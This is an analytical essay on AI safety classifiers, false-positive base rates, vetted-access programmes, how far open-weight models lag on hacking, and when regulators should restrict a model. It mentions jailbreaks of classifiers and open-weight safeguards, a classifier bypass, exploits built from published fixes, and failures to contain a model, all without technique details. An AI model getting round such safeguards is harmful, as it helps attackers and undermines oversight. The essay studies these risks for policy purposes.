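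Only about one in 1,050 of the classifier's flags is correct. This is the base-rate problem, which doctors also face when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of benign requests, it would stop about 500 of them, and one flag in 54 would be correct.

Given these ratios, a single flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it, so a developer should not ban or report anyone on that basis alone. The classifier may still be justified. If any of the 9.5 requests might lead to an epidemic, it could be reasonable to ask 10,000 people to put up with a refusal.

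Counting single requests may understate the protection, because someone planning a biological attack would probably need many answers. If each hazardous request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of five in a row getting through would be about one in three million. In practice the chances are not independent, since an attacker can retry and a method that works once may well work again. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

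### Fable 5 and the safety margin

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, in the company's tests, the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic could have delayed the release for weeks or months to build a more precise classifier, but it chose to release the model immediately to people who wanted it for other uses.

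Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dual-use ones, and it calls these the safety margin. The margin allows for small classifier errors and for minor bypasses such as the one Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin in cybersecurity than any of its earlier models, and in biology it blocked nearly the whole subject.

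Widening the margin usually brings smaller and smaller gains in safety. In the example of a million requests, suppose the developer widens the margin until the classifier catches 99% of the hazardous requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The classifier now stops 0.4 more hazardous requests and 40,000 more benign ones. A developer might still accept that trade-off for a pandemic virus, but it would be hard to justify for most other dangers.

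In early August Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on biology. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. The company reported that biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people understand their symptoms and lab results and study biology, and it gave doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

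The 85% figure is hard to interpret. The August announcement applies it to all biology fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither source gives the number of fallbacks that remained. For example, if the original classifier had caught 20,000 biology questions in every million requests, an 85% cut would still leave 3,000.

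The loss to professional biologists is easier to see. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, has a less restricted version for vetted users, called Mythos 5.1. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 for the same help gets an answer from an Opus model instead.

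Ordinary users also face smaller problems. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a request can fall back to Opus because of something the user did not write. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that Anthropic charges customers who pay by usage for biology requests it blocks before answering, and charges separately for the Opus answer. The company does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but someone with a harmless question can also be charged for a blocked request.

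### What rerouting and vetting change

Suppose that, of the 10,000 benign requests flagged in the example, 8,000 are everyday questions that a weaker model can answer well enough. The other 2,000 come from professionals who need the stronger model. A vetting programme approves the senders of 1,500 of these. It also mistakenly approves someone who sends one of the 10 hazardous requests.

| Arrangement | Benign requests that lose out | Hazardous requests the strong model answers |
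|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the classifier flags | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Also exempt vetted users | 500 | 1.45 |

Rerouting removes most of the burden without exposing the strong model to any more hazardous requests, but it works only while the weaker model can't give an attacker much help. Whether this condition held was already doubtful in the June dispute, when Opus 4.8, the fallback for cybersecurity, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Fallback models also improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a test of protein design, ahead of Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%. Anthropic has therefore had to put safeguards on its Opus models too, so a request that falls back to Opus may be blocked again.

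Vetting users involves a more obvious trade-off. In the last row, 1,500 more benign requests get a proper answer, but the strong model answers nearly three times as many hazardous ones. This may still be worthwhile, because the developer knows who its vetted users are and can watch their accounts more closely. Because hazardous requests are so few, wrongly admitting even one user matters a great deal, and the admission criteria deserve as much attention as the classifier's accuracy.

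### Who qualifies for trusted access

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is for organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. It had about 50 participants at launch, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Another 150 organisations joined in June, including power, water, health care and communications companies.

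Other security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it offered only Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic then added Mythos and divided the programme into three levels of access, so that a team can apply for the level that suits its work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

Biologists had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in late August that the first participants had joined a programme for life scientists, which the company was developing with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models, more than two months after the launch of Fable 5. Researchers can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It relaxes only the safeguards on biology, so an approved virologist does not also get help with hacking. This is sensible, because the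 grounds for trusting someone with viruses do not show that they can be trusted with hacking.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. It also runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity.

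These programmes give AI companies considerable power over other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to a rival that has it. OpenAI's rules for life scientists also favour established institutions over independent researchers or small laboratories with no service agreement, however good their research is.

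Vetting also requires users to give up some privacy. In June, Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the company was considering identity checks and might store a scan of a user's identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A hospital might reasonably hesitate to send patients' records on those terms. Anthropic is introducing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which should help large organisations more than individuals.

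### Why biology separates better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns that knowledge from a small number of documents. They do not expect filtering to work for general tendencies such as toxicity. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

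Hacking depends heavily on programming skill, which a model acquires from a huge amount of ordinary code, rather than on a set of rare facts or a general tendency. Even if a developer removed every article about computer security from the training data, a model that was good enough at programming might still detect that a pump controller accepts commands without checking who sent them. To remove that ability, the developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this, but its explanation for the success in biology gives little reason to expect the same with computer attacks.

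Classifiers also seem to have more trouble with hacking. Anthropic told users in the autumn that its rates of wrongly blocked requests were lowest for biology, attempts to copy its models' abilities, and the development of advanced AI models. It did not list cybersecurity, and it warned people who use Fable for routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

Anthropic's benchmark scores are consistent with this. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the versions and tests differ, and few of the scientific tasks may have involved dangerous biology. But it suggests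 that safeguards can interfere noticeably with ordinary programming while barely affecting a lot of scientific work.

Even in biology, the separation works much better for the public than for professionals. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure. A classifier given only a request to isolate such a toxin cannot distinguish someone making a medicine from someone making a poison. But it can recognise a question about hay fever as harmless, and most people ask questions of that sort.

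In early June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-class model's hacking abilities. The difficulty was making the safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5 came out a week later with strong safeguards that the company admitted were not very precise.

Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, but sends an Opus model requests to write an exploit or do penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic expects users of its programming tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from allowing work that the company used to block, so the figure does not show that the classifier got 60% better at telling attackers from defenders.

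The new line fits the two sides' needs slightly better than the old one, because an engineer at a water utility can often repair a flaw without a working attack, whereas an intruder needs one. But the model now gives both of them the first step, and the intruder may be able to develop the attack with another tool. Some defenders also lose out because they need a working attack to find out how serious a flaw is or to persuade a manager to pay for the repair.

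Developers can also control the form of a model's help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never instruct Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. This is probably the best way yet found to give defenders most of the benefit without vetting each of them in detail. A customer could still learn about flaws in other companies' systems, because many companies use the same open-source software and a flaw in one copy is usually present in the others.

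### What outsiders have tested

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from the companies that sell the models, though outsiders have also tested the classifiers. Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group FAR.AI all tried to defeat versions of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity safeguards and the security company Gray Swan to run automated tests. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

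These tests measure how often hazardous requests get through, but they provide little evidence of how often harmless ones are stopped. Public evidence of that comes mainly from the companies' own percentages and users' complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but their reaction does not show how many useful answers people lost.

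An independent body could measure this fairly cheaply by collecting a few thousand real questions from clinics, vaccine laboratories and utilities, sending them to the models, and having specialists judge the answers. It would need to report the results separately for each profession, since the average could be low even if a safeguard made the model nearly useless to virologists.

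## How long restricting one model keeps a capability scarce

A safety classifier on one model protects very little if an attacker can get the same help from another. The June order had this problem because, according to Anthropic's evidence, several other models could already find the flaws that worried officials. A restriction's effect depends on how long the capability stays hard to get elsewhere, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

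### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what other models, tools and published knowledge already allow. The idea became prominent in early 2024, when the US Commerce Department was preparing a report on open-weight models for the president, and researchers were warning that such models could help people make bioweapons or run scams. A policy brief had already urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps:

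1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

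Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. The low estimate depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools, an assumption that looked safer in 2024 than it does now. They also warned that the six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, because they don't include weighing the risk against the benefits.

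Developers now use marginal risk to decide how closely to check a new model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, and a simplified evaluation for one well below them. Employees of Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped write it. They have an interest in where these thresholds are set because Z.ai's GLM models have been among the most capable open-weight models.

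Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a lot of risk. If each model adds 5% to the danger, every release looks acceptable, but after 14 releases the danger has nearly doubled. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Comparing a model with its rivals creates a similar problem. If five companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully argue that restricting its own would change nothing, even though restricting all five might change a great deal.

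### How far behind are open-weight models?

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale of general ability. He took the best open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

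The research group Epoch AI has measured both general ability and hacking, using indexes that combine different tests. On its general index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models in the first part of 2026. In October, Alexander Barry reported a larger gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking.

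Two governments have run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for 70 short hacking tasks and for simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as hacking.

| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight model | Months behind |
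|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best | 4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other subjects seems to depend on what each developer has concentrated on and how much closed models have recently improved at hacking. The Epoch AI and Raschka figures point to a larger lag in hacking, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and open-weight developers then had to catch up.

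The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka's figures for the gap at release of other major open-weight models range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 175 for Ergo, with no steady trend.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look closer than they are. AISI's range instead comes from the difference between short tasks, where GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, and long simulated attacks, where it was nearly seven months behind.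 The long attacks are closer to what an intruder does, though they had no defenders fighting back.

A regulator needs to know how soon attackers could get a model that is good enough for the job, which none of these figures quite measures. That model may be well below the frontier, and a rival's hosted version may arrive long before an open-weight one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Restricting one company's model may therefore delay attackers by only weeks, unless its rivals keep their own safeguards strong.

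However, not everyone who can download a model can run it yet. The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. That barrier looks fairly low, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models it matched. The barrier also falls over time, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

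### No comparable figure for biology

Nobody appears to have published a measured gap for dangerous biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The nearest thing to an estimate is too vague to use for planning. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" two leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

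The gap between open-weight models and the frontier could be quite different in biology than in hacking. An open-weight developer who filtered virology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might match the frontier at programming but stay far behind it on pathogens, while one who trained on the unfiltered papers might catch up quickly. A regulator who used the hacking figure to decide how long to withhold a virology tool would be guessing.

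### Are a few months enough?

In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the gap between frontier and publicly available models is "at most a few months, not years". They add that a single discovery that made training cheaper could end the scarcity before anyone had prepared. They challenge supporters of restriction to say whether they would also control open-weight releases, access to hosted models and even the movement of researchers between countries. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* and thinks that governments can no longer confine these hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

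AISI is more hopeful about similar figures, describing the gap as preparation time when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get comparable models without the safeguards. Project Glasswing tested this idea. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which the paper considers similarly strong at building complete attacks, came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview.

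Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which runs Glasswing and competes with Z.ai, but the number is still the best evidence that defenders used their head start. However, it counts flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until a repair reaches the software's users. Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws at once, and the industry can repair 200 a month. If an equally good open-weight model arrives after three months, attackers can still find 400 unrepaired flaws, but if it arrives after six months, all of them will have been repaired. With numbers like these, it matters a great deal whether the true gap is closer to Raschka's figure or to Epoch AI's.

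Security fixes can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A weaker model can therefore exploit flaws that only a stronger one could have found. This makes early access less valuable wherever software makers publish fixes long before they ship them, and Mozilla could shorten that interval without anyone restricting a model.

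Supporters of restriction can also reply that the length of the gap partly depends on policy. Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers. Limits on who can use a stronger model may also slow rivals that train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In June the head of a security firm told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. That claim looks weaker since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the gap might have been even smaller without the controls. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to them.

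Some policies would barely change the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. On Raschka's figures, a ban on American open-weight releases would have prevented Ergo's release but left the three-month gap unchanged, because a Chinese company made the model that set the gap.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

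Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening only because it had not published the weights. A company that starts with a hosted model can still publish the weights later, but it cannot undo their publication.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. One reason is that once a single skilled team removes the safety training and publishes the modified model, people with no skill can download it. They recommend that developers test what a determined attacker could get out of a model after modifying it, and suspend the release if those capabilities cross a red line.

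The permanence of an open-weight release matters less when the same capability is about to spread anyway. If a company publishes a model that is good at hacking three months before another company would have published an equally good one, the release can't be undone, but most of the harm it adds comes from those three months. If nobody else would have published such a model for five years, the added harm lasts much longer. The case for extra precaution is therefore strongest for open-weight models at or beyond the frontier, and weak for those that only match what people can already download.

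Extra precaution also has drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter the model later. Researchers need the weights for some studies of how models reason and fail, including some of AISI's. Small companies can build on a published model instead of paying to train one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that keeping some models closed might concentrate a lot of power, and that it is still unclear how much risk open weights add.

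Many of these benefits do not require the newest model. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a program that lets farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a phone with no signal. A rule that delayed only the most capable open-weight models would not affect either.

Defenders are the hard case because they need models close to the frontier. Models good at hacking can greatly help both defenders and attackers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have such tools too, Baptista and Chen reported.

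Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for that requirement. Even after the delay, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques.

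Two weeks is also too short to protect many people, since a hospital that installs patches once a month might not have installed any by then. A delay of several months, limited to open-weight models that match or exceed the best closed ones in hacking, would give defenders more time and leave nearly all other open-weight work unaffected. Small security teams would also have to wait those months unless they could get vetted access in the meantime. The delay would also need the cooperation of Chinese developers. Z.ai has at least endorsed a framework that recommends staged releases, though the framework lets the developer decide how long each stage lasts.

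## When a hazard in a model justifies restricting the model

A government that finds a dangerous capability in a model can delay its release, require a safety classifier, limit access to vetted users, or keep it off the market. A hazard justifies keeping the model off the market only if the expected harm remaining under the narrower measures would outweigh the model's benefits. That often depends more on how well those measures work than on how dangerous the model is.

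### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains in some detail when a precaution is acceptable. The Commission wrote it with health and the environment in mind, so it applies directly to a pandemic but only by analogy to a cyberattack. Regulators should first obtain a scientific evaluation that identifies the danger and states how uncertain it is. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If they act, their measures should meet six conditions.

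A measure should be proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen. Regulators should not aim for zero risk, and they should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. But the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. It cites the European Court of Justice's 1998 judgments on the British beef export ban during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, which held that institutions may act before it is fully clear how serious a risk is. For a frontier model, a regulator would have to check whether a classifier or vetted access could protect people equally well before withholding the model from everyone.

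Tests for a hazard should also be proportional. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with cheap ones. In one hacking test, the model gets the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. If it fails even with that help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, and the regulator may be able to stop testing. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, so the regulator would require more realistic and expensive tests until it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

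Non-discrimination requires regulators to treat comparable situations alike. If two companies' models can find the same software flaws, a regulator should restrict both or neither. The June order violated this principle if Anthropic was right that rival models had every ability the bypass exposed. A stricter rule for an open-weight model with the same abilities would be easier to defend, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

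Consistency means that precautions should resemble those in similar areas where the science is complete. Governments already let approved laboratories handle dangerous viruses, so it would be odd to forbid those laboratories from using a model that answers questions about the viruses.

The Commission also calls for comparing the short- and long-term costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. It gives public health more weight than economic considerations. That priority gives little guidance on AI models, because withholding one might prevent an epidemic but might also delay a vaccine.

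Regulators should review a precaution as the science develops, and the European Commission ties the timing of reviews more to new findings than to a fixed schedule. For a restricted AI model, the key finding may be that people can now get the same capability elsewhere, which can happen within months. An expiry date would probably be safer, because officials would have to justify keeping the restriction.

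Finally, a government can require someone to produce the missing evidence. European law treats medicines and pesticides as hazardous until their makers show otherwise, though the European Commission rejects this as a general rule. A government could reasonably require an AI developer to show that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with a virus.

### A simple comparison

Suppose a model brings a total benefit B and, if nobody restricts it, an expected harm H in the same units. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together.) A domain-level safeguard gives up a share f of the benefit and removes a share s of the harm. Withholding the model gives up all the benefit and removes a share m of the harm, which may be less than all of it because attackers can use other models. The three options are then worth:

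- Release without restrictions: B − H
- Release with the safeguard: (1 − f)B − (1 − s)H
- Withhold the model: −(1 − m)H

Withholding is better than the safeguard only if:

(m − s)H > (1 − f)B

The left side is the extra harm that withholding prevents, and the right side is the extra benefit it gives up. The table uses illustrative values of 100 for B, 0.05 for f and 0.95 for m, which do not describe any real model.

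| Share of harm the safeguard removes (s) | Safeguard beats no restriction if H exceeds | Withholding beats the safeguard if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 6 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | about 211 |
| 0.2 | 25 | about 127 |

With the best safeguard, withholding the model prevents only another 5% of the harm, so the harm has to be 19 times the benefit to justify withholding it. With the worst safeguard, withholding prevents another 75%, so the harm need only be slightly larger than the benefit. Withholding might therefore be justified for a less dangerous model that has no effective safeguard, but not for a very dangerous model that has one.

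A small increase in s can greatly raise the threshold for withholding when the safeguard is already good. If s rose from 0.9 to 0.94, the threshold would rise from 1,900 to 9,500. If s stayed at 0.9 but the safeguard blocked twice as many useful requests, raising f to 0.1, the threshold would fall only to 1,800. If the safeguard removed as much harm as withholding would, withholding would never be the better choice, however large H was.

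B and H should each count only what the model adds to what people already have. B is therefore small for most users of Fable 5, who had a close substitute, and H is smaller when an attacker can use other models.

### Four hazards

Biological misuse is probably the hazard with the most careful estimates of H. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus. Its model multiplies the number of people with various kinds of training by the shares who could make a virus, escape detection and want to try, then by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number who would die. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such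 an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

The nearest thing to an estimate of s, the effect of safeguards, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong records in forecasting. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders. In these forecasts, the two safeguards together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%.

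If H is $100 billion a year, s is 0.9 and the other illustrative numbers stay the same, withholding the model is better than releasing it with safeguards only if its benefits are worth less than about $5 billion a year. If s is 0.2, that threshold rises to about $79 billion. The calculation is rough because Righetti's estimate covers all AI systems with these abilities, and the experts' 89% depends partly on screening that an AI company cannot provide. The experts also assumed closed weights. The calculation still suggests that a widely used hosted model with strong safeguards should usually stay available.

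It gives a different answer for an open-weight model that contains knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen, because users can remove its refusals, so s may be close to zero. Even then, a government does not have to withhold the whole model. It could stop the developer from publishing the weights but allow hosted access, or require the developer to filter out the dangerous material before training.

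For computer attacks, s is probably lower and f higher, because defenders and intruders ask for much the same help. This would strengthen the case for withholding a model if m stayed high, but m falls as other developers catch up. Withholding a model from defenders can also cause attacks to succeed. Permanent withholding will therefore rarely pass the test. A few months of vetted access before general release is more likely to pass, provided defenders use the time to fix the flaws they find. The Amazon bypass appears to have been an extreme case. If every other model could do the same work, m was close to zero, and no value of H could have justified the shutdown on those grounds.

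Discrimination in hiring seldom justifies restricting a model. Auditing the employer's ranking tool can remove much of the harm without affecting people who use the same model to write code, and an employer who loses access to the model can discriminate with an older one. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even "hiring" may be too broad a category, since it covers both automated decisions about people and software that only reads scanned documents.

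The harm could still be very large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes illegal discrimination against large numbers of people among the risks developers should treat as intolerable. If thousands of employers relied on one biased model, the same applicants might be rejected by all of them. A regulator could then reasonably order the developer to correct the model or stop selling it for hiring. The regulator would have to keep the model off the market entirely only if neither measure worked, which is hard to imagine.

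Loss of control fits the comparison least well. There is no single subject to block, and a model can do damage before it has any customers, so withholding it from the public may prevent almost none of the harm. The relevant choice is whether to isolate and monitor the model or to stop its training or internal use. OpenAI lost 11 days of frontier training to its pause in September, which is a small loss compared with the benefits of a finished model. If a developer has recently failed to contain a model, a pause until it has fixed the problem is easy to justify. A permanent halt would need evidence that containment cannot be made to work, and the evidence on misalignment so far does not show that.

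### When nobody knows the probabilities

A good safeguard also makes it less important to know H exactly. When s is 0.9, the safeguard is the best of the three options for any H between about 6 and 1,900, so two experts whose estimates of H differ by a factor of 300 could still both recommend it. When s is 0.2, the range is only 25 to 127.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The chatbots agreed with each other much more closely, but that does not make their estimates more trustworthy. Estimates also become less certain for more capable models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due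 to AI Misuse* (2025), ransomware experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes when asked to imagine more capable AI.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single probability with two numbers. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which CSET calls the belief. All three hidden sides might also have stars, so the chance could be as high as four in six, which CSET calls the plausibility.

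A regulator could calculate H with both the low and the high probability. If the same option is better both times, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If a safeguard is better at the low probability but withholding the model is better at the high one, the regulator has to decide how cautious to be. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recounts that European courts accept restrictive measures when studies cannot determine a risk but real harm to public health remains likely if it materialises, so long as the measures are objective and non-discriminatory. Raman and colleagues would also allow for uncertainty by setting limits with a margin of safety.

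Neither number covers harms that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is the central difficulty with frontier AI, because the list of outcomes that need probabilities is uncertain. B also leaves out unforeseen benefits, so these omissions are more a reason to distrust a close result than to restrict every model.

### Irreversible harm and delay

A government can release a withheld model later, but it cannot reverse an epidemic or recall published weights. The comparison so far has left out this difference by treating withholding as permanent. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when that comparison slightly favours release, if officials expect to learn something in the meantime.

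A delay also gives up much less benefit than a ban. Suppose a model is useful for two years, its benefits arrive evenly, and it has the weak safeguard that removes 20% of the harm. A three-month delay gives up an eighth of the remaining benefit, or about 12. If defenders use those months to halve the harm that the safeguard leaves, the delay is worthwhile once H exceeds about 30. Permanent withholding is then the best option only if H exceeds about 238, compared with 127 when delay isn't an option. The delay would give up more if most of the benefits came early, and it would achieve little if defenders did nothing.

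*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology under this kind of uncertainty. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

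A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (long-run loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, these start at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Their product is 0.005, so a sector should adopt the technology only if its gain this year is more than 0.5% of what it could lose. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 0.2 to about 0.08, and more sectors can safely adopt.

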